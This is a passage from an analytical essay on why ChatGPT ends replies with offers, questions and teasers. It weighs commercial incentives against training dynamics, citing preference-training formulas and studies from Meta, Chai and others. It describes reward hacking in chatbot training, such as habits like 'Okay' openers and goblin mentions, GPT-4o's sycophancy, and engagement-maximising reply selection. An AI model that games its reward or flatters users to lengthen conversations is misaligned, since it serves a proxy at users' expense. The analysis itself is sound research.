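Closing offers could also get past a process like this, since a tester who finds them tiresome has only a personal impression to weigh against good metrics. But OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, whereas people had been complaining about ChatGPT's closing questions since at least March 2023. A faulty update could explain why follow-ups became worse in a particular month, but not why they lasted for years. For that, either the cause must have survived many updates or OpenAI must not have minded the follow-ups very much.

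After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned a trial stage for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and better measures of long-term usefulness. Closing offers arguably count as part of personality, though the company didn't mention them.

### What OpenAI has said about follow-ups since

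OpenAI's comments on follow-ups themselves are much shorter. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, dated 3 March 2026, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary "dead ends" and other interruptions to the flow of conversation. Two days later, it advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower model for complex work, as needing less back and forth. On 16 March, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve "follow-up tone" and reduce teaser-style phrasing. One of its examples, "If you want…", also begins many ordinary offers.

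Ten months after promising to take such problems more seriously before launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 with a habit of writing teasers, which it moved to reduce 13 days later. OpenAI may have caused the teasers by training the model to avoid dead ends, but the notes don't make that connection. "Dead ends" may have meant refusals and unhelpful answers, and the teasers may have been older than GPT-5.3. The reviewers may have missed the teasers, which would make them an oversight, or noticed them and thought them too minor to delay the release, which would mean OpenAI knowingly let them through.

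The wording suggests that OpenAI didn't regard follow-ups in general as a mistake, since improving their tone implies keeping them. In May 2026 the company went a little further with GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new model would give the same information without unnecessary formatting, emojis and follow-up questions. The word "unnecessary" again implies that some follow-ups would remain.

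These notes show that OpenAI knew about teasers by mid-March 2026 and excessive follow-up questions by early May, and wanted fewer of both. OpenAI didn't explain in them where the habits came from, how often they occurred or what staff knew before the release. It published a long account of the training and the decision in the case of flattery, but only a few lines about the improvement in follow-ups, so the cause of the follow-ups is still unclear.

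### Whether longer conversations pay

Users who suspect a commercial motive usually reason that a company earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer. That depends on how the company is paid. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, so an extra message earns nothing directly. It may still help to sell or renew a subscription if the user finds more uses for the product or reaches the limit of a free plan. OpenAI reasons similarly in hoping that satisfied users will want ChatGPT "to do more" for them, and this reasoning favours offers of real work over trivia.

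Longer conversations also give companies more data about which replies people want, because users accept offers, correct mistakes and give thumbs-ups. The GPT-4o episode shows that OpenAI has used such ratings in training. One more message about celebrities is probably worth very little, but a company with hundreds of millions of users collects many such messages.

Advertising, which is new to ChatGPT, makes the connection more direct. In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads for American users of the free and $8-a-month plans (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not show them near sensitive topics such as mental health.

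The business has grown quickly since then. OpenAI opened a self-service tool for advertisers in May. It says small and medium-sized businesses now make up a material share of its advertising business and that the share of revenue from outside the United States is growing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, the company projects $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have presented themselves as ad-free.

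The incentive to prolong a conversation depends on what advertisers pay for. Before ads launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI planned to charge for views, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reshape digital playbook with view-based pricing*. Under that system, any extra exchange with room for another ad can bring in money, on any topic. About ten weeks after the first ads appeared, OpenAI added the option to pay only for clicks, with bids of $3 to $5 per click, according to The Next Web. It later let advertisers bid for sales and other results, which EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* describes as a response to doubts about whether the ads worked. Advertisers can still pay for views.

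When advertisers pay for clicks and sales, OpenAI has less reason to value the length of a conversation and more reason to value whether it leads towards a purchase. An offer to compare blood pressure monitors could be worth a good deal more to most advertisers than a list of famous heart patients. Questions about the user's needs might also help, because OpenAI chooses ads partly from the context and intent of the current conversation, and the user's answer supplies both. These sources contain no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to ask questions for this purpose, and doing so would contradict the Spec's rule against pursuing revenue.

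The timing is also evidence against advertising as the original cause of follow-ups. Users complained about ChatGPT's closing questions almost three years before OpenAI announced the ads. OpenAI reduced teasers in March 2026 and follow-up questions in May, while expanding its advertising business. Anthropic, which shows no ads, has also told Claude to make offers and ask questions. Advertising could still give OpenAI a reason to keep follow-ups or bring them back.

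Computing costs push in the other direction. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing power at more than $9 billion. The article doesn't separate the cost of answering users from the cost of training models, so we can't work out what a single message costs. But a pointless exchange clearly costs something, and an ad-free subscription brings in no advertising income to offset it. If OpenAI considered only this month's costs, it would want subscribers to get a complete answer and leave.

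On the free plan, whether an extra message makes or loses money depends on how often it leads to a paid click. If one in a thousand did, at $3 per click, the average extra message would earn 0.3 cents. I don't know whether that would cover the cost of computing, and the true rate could be far lower or higher. Advertising is also still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's projected ad revenue for 2026 is about an eighth of its total revenue for 2025.

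So a company has less commercial reason to prolong conversations than to encourage habitual use. One that sells subscriptions and spends heavily on computing would benefit most from people who come back every day, ask for something worthwhile and don't linger. OpenAI says it wants something close to this, and the October memo shows that it wanted more of it. An offer that teaches people to rely on ChatGPT for more kinds of work serves this motive well, but a teaser that turns a finished answer into half an hour of trivia does little for it unless it also brings people back.

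OpenAI has sometimes accepted a loss of loyal users. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users protested that its replacement was colder. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the old model every day, which the magazine estimated at about 100,000 people. Such users count as successes under a return metric. But they were a small share of all users, so losing them is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if removing one of the chatbot's habits reduced daily use by several per cent.

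## How a training signal can reward continuation

If raters slightly prefer replies that end with an offer, preference training can, in theory, lead a chatbot to end most of its replies that way. ChatGPT's closing offers could therefore have arisen without a commercial motive or a written instruction.

### From a slight preference to a habit

A developer usually starts by showing raters two replies to the same message and asking which is better. The reward model has to give each reply a score that fits these choices. A popular way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

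chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the scores are equal if raters split evenly. Suppose two replies are identical except that one ends with an offer, and raters choose that one 55 times out of 100. The odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, so the reply with the offer scores 0.20 higher.

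The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. With no restraint, the chatbot could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called beta sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard result for the best a model can do under this arrangement. The new probability of each reply is its starting probability times exp(score / beta), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when we compare replies with an offer to replies without one:

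trained odds of an offer = starting odds × exp(gap / beta)

If the starting model makes an offer in 20% of its replies, the odds of an offer are 0.25. With a reward gap of 0.2 and a beta of 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, to 1.85, so the trained model makes an offer in about 65% of its replies. With a beta of 0.05, training multiplies the odds by about 55, and the rate reaches about 93%.

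Nobody in this example wanted offers in 93% of replies. The raters were nearly indifferent to offers, and the developer never mentioned them. A rater who compares two replies sees one offer, which may look friendly, but doesn't experience receiving hundreds of them.

The same formula can also make offers rarer. If raters prefer the reply without the offer 55 to 45, a beta of 0.1 reduces the rate of offers from 20% to about 3%. Under this formula, a weak preference produces a strong habit, which could equally be a habit of rarely making offers. This could have happened to clarifying questions, if Zhang and colleagues are right that raters mark them down.

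The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model makes offers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, for any property a reply either has or lacks, training changes the rate least when the starting model almost always or almost never produces it. If the model in the example began with offers in only 1% of replies, a beta of 0.1 would raise the rate to 7%, and a beta of 0.05 to 36%. Preference training can therefore increase offers much more when a developer's example dialogues often end with one than when they rarely do.

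Several rounds of training can have the same effect as one stronger round. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds are roughly equivalent to one round with beta divided by k, if the developer measures drift from the latest model each time. In the example, the first round with beta at 0.1 raises offers from 20% to 65%, and the second raises them to 93%. A habit could therefore grow with each update even if the raters' taste never changed.

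### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes an ideal end point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that developers' actual methods only approximate this objective. Developers may also stop training long before the model reaches the end point.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a very large beta keeps the model near its starting behaviour, while a beta close to zero concentrates it on the highest-scoring replies it could already produce. But the number means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used a beta of 0.02 in their experiment, so 0.1 and 0.05 aren't absurdly low, but their reward model may have scored replies on a different scale.

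The example also assumes that an offer always adds exactly 0.20. Real offers vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high scores can then decide the outcome. Suppose that, for some question, nine in ten of the offers a model might make lower the score by 0.1, while the tenth raises it by 0.5. The average offer lowers the score slightly. With a beta of 1, offers become a little rarer. With a beta of 0.1, they rise from 20% of replies to about 79%, and nearly all of them are the high-scoring kind. Users would benefit if those offers were useful, but teasers could become common in the same way if the reward model gave them high scores just for how they sound.

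A split of 55 to 45 can also hide disagreement. Every rater may be nearly indifferent, or 55 in 100 may always like offers while the other 45 always dislike them. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second, those 45 get a chatbot that makes offers they dislike. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) predicted people's choices better on one dataset by learning separate weights for each rater, so tastes evidently differ from person to person.

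It is uncertain whether real raters like follow-ups at all. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures several traits, including "ends with a follow-up question", in three collections of human comparisons. That trait's relevance, which is roughly how often it distinguished the two replies, was 0.13, 0.20 and 0.28. The relevance of being more concise ranged from 0.47 to 0.79. However, relevance doesn't measure which reply the raters chose, which is what the formula needs.

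### Two habits that nobody asked for

Training can make an unplanned habit common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' judgments. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% in 200 training steps. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.37. The psychologists presumably had nothing against "Okay", and one such reply is harmless, but the repetition was a problem.

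The trained chatbot also tended to end with a question offering two options. When someone said that praying was all they could do, it asked whether they had anything else to talk about, "or would you like to just keep going with this?" This closely resembles the follow-ups people complain about in ChatGPT.

I put more weight on the "Okay" count than on the questions. The researchers told a second language model to look for bad habits such as stacked questions and formulaic closers, which may partly explain why it found some. Counsellors are also supposed to ask questions, so a reward model built from psychologists' judgments may favour questions more than one built from ratings of factual answers.

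OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar accident and explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward meant to encourage that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to give higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem.

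The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but during training, mentions of the creatures also became more common in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks a loop may have contributed, in which the model used the words more often, some of its outputs became example dialogues, and later training on those examples made the words more common still. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, the company's coding tool.

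This is good evidence that a reward can give OpenAI's models a verbal habit nobody requested, and that a written ban may be added later to correct it. It isn't evidence that closing offers arose the same way. OpenAI could check by comparing the rewards for replies with and without an offer, as it did for goblins, but its account covers only mentions of creatures.

### Scoring a reply or a whole conversation

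Developers typically train a chatbot on one reply at a time. A reward model scores each reply based on the conversation so far, and training doesn't continue the conversation past that reply. The score doesn't depend on whether a user would have answered, so an offer of further help raises it only if raters like how the offer looks.

Scoring whole conversations changes the incentive. Suppose each reply earns 0.1, and after each reply the user continues with probability p. The first reply earns 0.1 for certain, the second adds 0.1 × p on average, the third adds 0.1 × p², and so on. The sum is:

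expected total = 0.1 / (1 − p)

If p, the chance of continuing after each reply, is 0.8, the conversation lasts five replies on average and earns a total reward of 0.5. If p is 0.9, it lasts ten replies and earns 1.0, although no single reply has improved. An offer that raises the chance of continuing from 0.8 to 0.9 just once adds only 0.05. A chatbot gains the full 0.5 by making offers at every turn.

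The model could even get a higher total reward by making its replies worse. Suppose raters find constant offers annoying, so each reply earns 0.06 instead of 0.1. If the offers still raise p to 0.9, the expected total is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for plain answers. Training on the total would then favour a habit that raters dislike, while scoring single replies would discourage it.

This result depends on adding up the scores for each reply. If the developer averages them instead, ten replies at 0.1 score the same as five, and the incentive to continue disappears. A penalty of 0.12 per reply also removes the incentive, because each reply then loses 0.02 and the chatbot scores highest by finishing early. So training on whole conversations doesn't by itself show that a company rewards long ones.

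Baldo and colleagues also ran their experiment with conversations of up to four chatbot replies, averaging the reward across replies. They hoped that a reward model that could see earlier replies might penalize repetition, but this didn't help much. The chatbot again started asking stacked questions and questions with built-in options, and the researchers' list of new bad habits included closing lines such as "Anything else I can support you with?" Since longer conversations earned no bonus, the reward model probably gave higher scores to such endings themselves, or to something that came with them.

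Some researchers have rewarded continuation on purpose. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), the training reward for a chatbot was a weighted sum of seven parts, including conversation length and the number of words elicited from the user. The part with the largest weight rewarded questions, giving a reply half a point for containing a word such as "what" or "why" and another half for a question mark. The stated reason was that asking questions is an important listening skill. Training on this reward would almost certainly teach a chatbot to ask questions, whether or not it needed the answers.

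Training that scores one reply at a time can also reward continuation if the reward model learned from what users did next, as with some of the signals Han and colleagues list. To tell whether training rewarded continuation, outsiders would therefore need to know what the reward model learned to predict and how much text it scored at a time.

### Removing one habit can encourage another

A developer who notices too many offers might deduct points for them during training. This should reduce offers, but it may not produce plain endings. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when a developer suppresses one rewarded feature and training moves towards another.

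The researchers demonstrated this with reply length. Reward models often favour long replies, so they trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token, a word-like unit of text. They tried no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy did not change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused these shifts.

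This is probably because qualifications take up space, so a model that has to be brief drops them first, and reward models tend to score confident answers well anyway. But the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and its flattery showed no statistically significant change. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in other setups.

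The formula for odds shows how something similar could happen with follow-ups. In a hypothetical example, a starting model ends 78% of its replies without a follow-up, 20% with an offer and 2% with a teaser. Raters prefer either kind of follow-up to a plain ending by 55 to 45. The developer then deducts 0.5 from the reward for every reply with an offer, but nothing for teasers, which are still too rare for the developer to notice.

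| Ending | Starting model | Beta 0.1, no penalty | Beta 0.1, offers penalised | Beta 0.05, no penalty | Beta 0.05, offers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 32% | 83% | 6% | 41% |
| Offer | 20% | 62% | 1% | 85% | Under 1% |
| Teaser | 2% | 6% | 16% | 9% | 59% |

The penalty nearly eliminates offers in both cases. With the weaker training, most of their share goes to plain endings and some to teasers, while with the stronger training, teasers become the most common ending. The penalty has removed the option that was crowding out the other two, without changing the raters' preferences or making teasers more attractive relative to plain endings.

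A developer who counted only offers would call this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a tester can't reliably tell a real repair from a substitution by scoring a fixed collection of replies, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The developer has to train or select with the corrected reward and then check the output for other changes. Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, the researchers found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

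Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply avoided the known bad habits, enlarging the training set by about half. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons, at 78.6% against 78.5%. When they trained the chatbot against it, the quality score still rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits they found were different. One was ending the conversation too curtly, with a single word such as "Night." Stacked questions also returned, even though the researchers had specifically targeted them.

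Reward bias substitution is an untested explanation for the changes in ChatGPT's phrasing. The timing could suggest it, since the leaked GPT-5 prompt of August 2025 bans ordinary offers and by March 2026 OpenAI was trying to reduce teasers. But the ban, if genuine, was in a system prompt, which doesn't by itself retrain the model, and OpenAI hasn't said that it penalised offers in training. Offers hadn't disappeared either, as the reply about heart valves contained both an offer and a teaser.

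### Why the result doesn't identify the signal

A researcher can't use the formula to infer the cause of follow-ups from their frequency alone. Suppose a chatbot makes offers in 65% of its replies. It may have started at 20% and been trained with a beta of 0.1 and raters who preferred offers 55 to 45. It may have started at 1%, with the same beta and raters who preferred offers 63 to 37. Or the example dialogues may have had offers in 65% of replies, and the raters may have had no preference. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to know the starting rate, the reward gap and beta, and ideally which other signals the developer added.

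Even the developer may not know why raters preferred some replies to others. Lamparth and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons. For example, replies with offers may also be longer or friendlier. If raters chose them for their friendliness, the reward model could still learn to reward the offer, and the comparisons might not reveal the mistake.

The company knows whether it trained the chatbot on hired raters' choices, thumbs ratings, further messages or return visits. Any of these signals could produce closing offers such as "Would you like me to...", but some make that result much easier to foresee than others. A company could easily miss that its hired raters preferred friendly endings, but it would have much less excuse for being surprised by closing offers if it had rewarded further messages.

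## Experiments that trained chatbots on user signals

Han and colleagues found that versions of Meta's assistant trained towards users' heart reactions asked roughly half as many closing questions as the version trained without them. So training on user signals can reduce follow-ups, whereas people complain that ChatGPT produces too many. The effect depends heavily on what users are doing when they give the signal.

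### Why hearts led to goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers built a reward model from a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. They then trained a large Llama model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied only the weight on hearts between versions. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

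| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Closing questions | Baseline rate | About half | About half |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The moderate version received about ten more hearts per 100,000 replies, a 10% increase, and ended about half as many replies with a question. Someone tracking only hearts would have had no reason to suspect such a large change in the endings. Average reply length changed by at most 2%, so shorter replies alone don't explain the drop in questions.

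The researchers counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?" These questions are similar to the offers people dislike in ChatGPT, but the count would exclude offers phrased as statements, such as "If you want, I can also explain".

Their explanation is that people tend to give a heart as a closing note. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The user's decision to leave probably led to both the chatbot's goodbye and the heart, rather than the goodbye causing the heart. But a reward model learns only which text goes with hearts, so it gave farewells high scores even when the user had just arrived. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

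In another example, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version keeps answering "Bye!" with good wishes. Asking what the user meant would have been sensible, so the training seems to have removed some useful questions along with the unwanted ones.

A reply that ends with a question, by contrast, is less likely to get a heart, because it usually comes in the middle of a conversation, when people are more likely to type an answer. In the researchers' example, a user is having a bad day, and both the baseline reply and the higher-scoring one ask whether the user would like to talk about it. The baseline then ends with "What's on your mind?", while the other ends with reassurance and a list of resources.

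This is good evidence that not every user signal rewards continuing the conversation, especially since Meta chose hearts partly for their link to return visits. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. A company that wanted people to come back could therefore use hearts as a proxy and end up with a chatbot that says goodbye too soon. The correlation doesn't prove that earning more hearts brings people back, since those who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more.

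Hearts could also affect how chatbots end their replies even if the chatbots aren't trained on hearts. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained for hearts correlated closely (0.95) with their actual heart rates. The researchers suggest using the score, together with other checks, to stop releases that would lower the heart rate. A company that did this would tend to choose versions with warm farewells over versions that kept asking questions.

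### Thumbs-ups have a similar bias

Another team at Meta found much the same problem with thumbs-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply and then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Training directly on this data would discourage clarifying questions and encourage pleasantries.

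OpenAI also added users' thumbs ratings as a training signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If ChatGPT's users behave like Meta's, these ratings probably didn't cause the model's tendency to keep conversations going, which reportedly bothered OpenAI's staff.

Thumbs-ups may have different effects in friendly chats and in factual conversations with ChatGPT. A signal that people give at the end of a conversation rewards whatever last replies usually look like. In a friendly chat, the last reply is usually a goodbye. People often ask ChatGPT for information, and the last reply is then usually the full answer. If the model already tends to add an offer such as "Would you like me to..." to full answers but not to the replies before them, most thumbs-ups would land on replies with offers. The reward model could then learn to favour offers, even though users were reacting to the answer. This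 is a guess about ChatGPT, and testing it would require OpenAI's data.

### Rewarding further messages

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has openly tried to make its chatbot keep users talking, and many ChatGPT users suspect OpenAI of doing the same. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that a chatbot made for casual conversation should be engaging and entertaining. In the simplest version of their method, they therefore labelled a reply as good if the user sent at least one more message, but requiring two worked better.

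At each turn, Chai's chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the reward model chose the one it scored as most likely to keep the user talking. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot, so this method can only promote habits the chatbot already has, but it can make them much more common. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of ending with a question, at least one of the four will do so in 59% of turns (1 − 0.8⁴), so a reward model that always chose the question would nearly triple the rate. With 16 candidates, which Chai also tried, the rate could reach 97%.

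A company could also produce follow-ups by choosing among a model's drafts, even if the model has no special preference for them and the system prompt never mentions them. Neither a leaked prompt nor a test of the model without the selection step would reveal this.

Chai compared three reward models in a 30-day A/B test. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new version, and the third combined the two. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

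| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations, but the reward model that ignored continuation brought back about twice as many additional users while barely lengthening conversations. The difference in retention is well outside the stated margins of error, which are about 4.5 percentage points each. OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits therefore matters in practice. At least on this app, a company that cared only about return visits would have done better to avoid replies that users rejected than to seek more messages.

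When replies were chosen for continuation, users asked for another version 8.7% less often than they did with no reward model, so on average they probably liked the replies and didn't just feel nagged to continue. Conversation length also depends on things other than wording. Conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay before each reply.

In a separate, shorter test, the continuation label increased conversation length by 51%. The abstract reports gains of up to 70%, higher than any in the main tables. The published paper also has unfinished passages, including a result given as "X%", so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The chatbot was a small model fine-tuned on novels and was very weak by current standards.

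Irvine and colleagues don't report how often the chosen replies ended with a question or a cliffhanger, but the rate very likely rose. In the experiment on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, a teaser drew many more messages than a plain farewell, so a reward model trained to predict further messages should learn to score teasers highly. That prediction could still be wrong. Meta's researchers might have expected training on hearts to favour helpful answers, but it led the chatbot to say "Bye!" instead.

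### Engagement as a product goal

Meta had a similar aim to Chai in developing its AI characters but was more cautious about user signals. Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is the amount of use among people who use them at all. Meta made 15 versions of the model in 2024 and 2025. It released eight of them after the public launch and tested each of those for a week against the previous version. Seven of the eight improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

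Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers also built a model to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and another to predict thumbs-ups. They judged such models too easy to exploit as direct rewards, so they used them to help rank candidate replies. The best candidates became training examples for the next version. Predictions about whether users would keep chatting therefore influenced what Meta's characters learned, though indirectly and alongside other signals.

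Version 12 shows what can happen when a developer pushes too hard on predicted engagement. The reward model built from user conversations scored it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but among real users breadth barely changed and depth fell 2.9%. Version 12 also used far too many emojis. The reward model built from internal conversations had scored it higher only 43.7% of the time, which the researchers later recognised as a warning. They now try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

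The same effect could limit follow-ups. A few might lengthen conversations, and training might then keep adding more because the reward model keeps scoring them highly, until users get tired of them. A company that ran A/B tests would notice if the irritation reduced use within the week, as it did here, but it could miss a habit that users found mildly annoying and put up with.

The researchers suspected that a habit such as overusing emojis can come from the conversation history as well as from the reward model, so they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Closing offers could plausibly spread in the same way, though nobody tested this. If ChatGPT's first reply ends with "Would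 you like me to...", the model has an example to imitate in its second reply, and old conversations used in later training contain many such examples. A developer could then remove every preference for offers from the reward model and still see them increase.

We can't tell from the engagement figures whether Meta's characters asked more questions. The researchers list response metrics for emojis, bulleted lists, refusals and preachy language, but not for closing questions. Some of the gains also came from features unrelated to how a reply ends. Version 10 could send unrequested pictures, which the researchers call the main driver of its 2.1% gain in breadth.

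### Planning for longer replies from the user

Developers can also design chatbots to get users to write more. In *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a planner that looks several turns ahead before choosing the chatbot's reply. Its two goals were to maximise the total length of the user's replies and to keep the conversation harmless. They call reply length a stand-in for engagement, and point out that many companies charge by the amount of text, so longer replies also bring in more money.

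At each turn, the chatbot proposes five replies. The planner converts the conversation and each reply into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small network trained on past conversations then repeatedly predicts how the exchange might continue, and a second network estimates how much the user would write. After two or three seconds, the planner picks the reply predicted to lead the user to write the most. Like Chai's system, the planner leaves the chatbot unchanged.

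In five-turn conversations that began with everyday topics, users wrote 148 more tokens in total than they did when the chatbot picked a reply at random. The gain was 37 tokens when the chatbot looked only one turn ahead. When it always chose its longest reply, users wrote 72 fewer tokens than under random choice.

But a language model played the users. These simulated users had no real questions to answer and no reason to leave, and every conversation lasted five turns whatever the chatbot said. The experiment therefore can't show that the planner would keep real people talking, but it does show that a system can pursue a distant goal, such as the length of a user's later replies, without anyone deciding what the chatbot should say to achieve it.

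The planner didn't always choose a reply with a question. In the researchers' example, someone asks the chatbot to name its favourite Hollywood actor and actress, and the winning reply begins "That's a tough one!" and praises Tom Hanks and Emma Stone. The example suggests that sounding enthusiastic can also draw people out, but none of the five candidates contained a question, so it doesn't show how a closing question would have scored.

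### Useful questions can disappear too

Ordinary preference training needs no data about what users do next. To see how it affects questions, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had models write the next message in place of one of the people in real conversations (*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, 2023). They then compared how often the people and the models checked or built on what the other person had said.

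They separated clarifying questions from what they call follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the speaker already understands. "Are you happy about the new position?" is a follow-up question in their sense, unlike "Would you like me to write a resignation letter?", which proposes more work. Their results are therefore better evidence about a chatbot's questions about what the user has said than about its offers.

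In conversations about emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, while GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, did so in 10.8%. People asked clarifying questions in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. Users were already complaining about ChatGPT's closing questions at the time. They may have disliked mostly its offers, which would explain why they complained even though the model asked too few questions of other kinds.

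To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate example dialogues and then to favour the replies that a language model had chosen in a large set of comparisons. They tested ten saved versions from each step. Imitation had no clear effect on whether the model asked questions at the points where people had asked them. Preference training reduced the agreement between the model and people, and longer training reduced it further.

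The frequency of questions changed less clearly. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but the margins of error overlap. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change too small and uncertain to count as a rise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training made the model ask at the wrong moments more than the claim that it made the model ask fewer clarifying questions. The researchers also tested Llama models that others had trained on human preferences. In these models, the combined rate of questions and acknowledgements fell by 7% with one training method and 12% with another.

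A likely reason is that, in the comparisons, questions appeared in only 13.8% of the preferred replies but 18.4% of the rejected ones. These figures count questions anywhere in a reply, not just at the end. The language model also judged the replies without seeing what a question would lead to. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar reason why clarifying questions are rare in commercial chatbots.

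An instruction had a much larger effect than the training did. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and use follow-up questions to continue the conversation, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, far above the human rate. But it was still poor at asking them where a person would have. Similarly, a model given the leaked Gemini prompt, which calls for a next step "whenever relevant", may follow the request much more reliably than the condition.

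If a developer wants a chatbot to ask useful questions but not pointless ones, its raters need a way to tell the two apart. In a user study for *CollabLLM* (2025), a project on making chatbots more active collaborators, people worked on a document with an AI writing assistant and rated their last three exchanges from 1 to 10. Under the rating guide, an assistant could earn a 7 or 8 for follow-up questions that moved the document forward, but one that repeatedly made the user clarify things would get a 3 or 4.

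The CollabLLM guide is more demanding than the EthicMind rubric, which gives high marks only to replies that encourage further dialogue. Under the CollabLLM guide, a question has to help finish the job. An assistant helping with a cover letter would presumably not raise its score by offering to explain the history of letter-writing. However, the guide is for judging assistants and doesn't cover how training on such ratings would change them.

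### What the studies leave uncounted

The experiments differ in which signal they used and whether the researchers wanted people to keep talking.

| Study | Signal | Was more engagement the goal? | Effect on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
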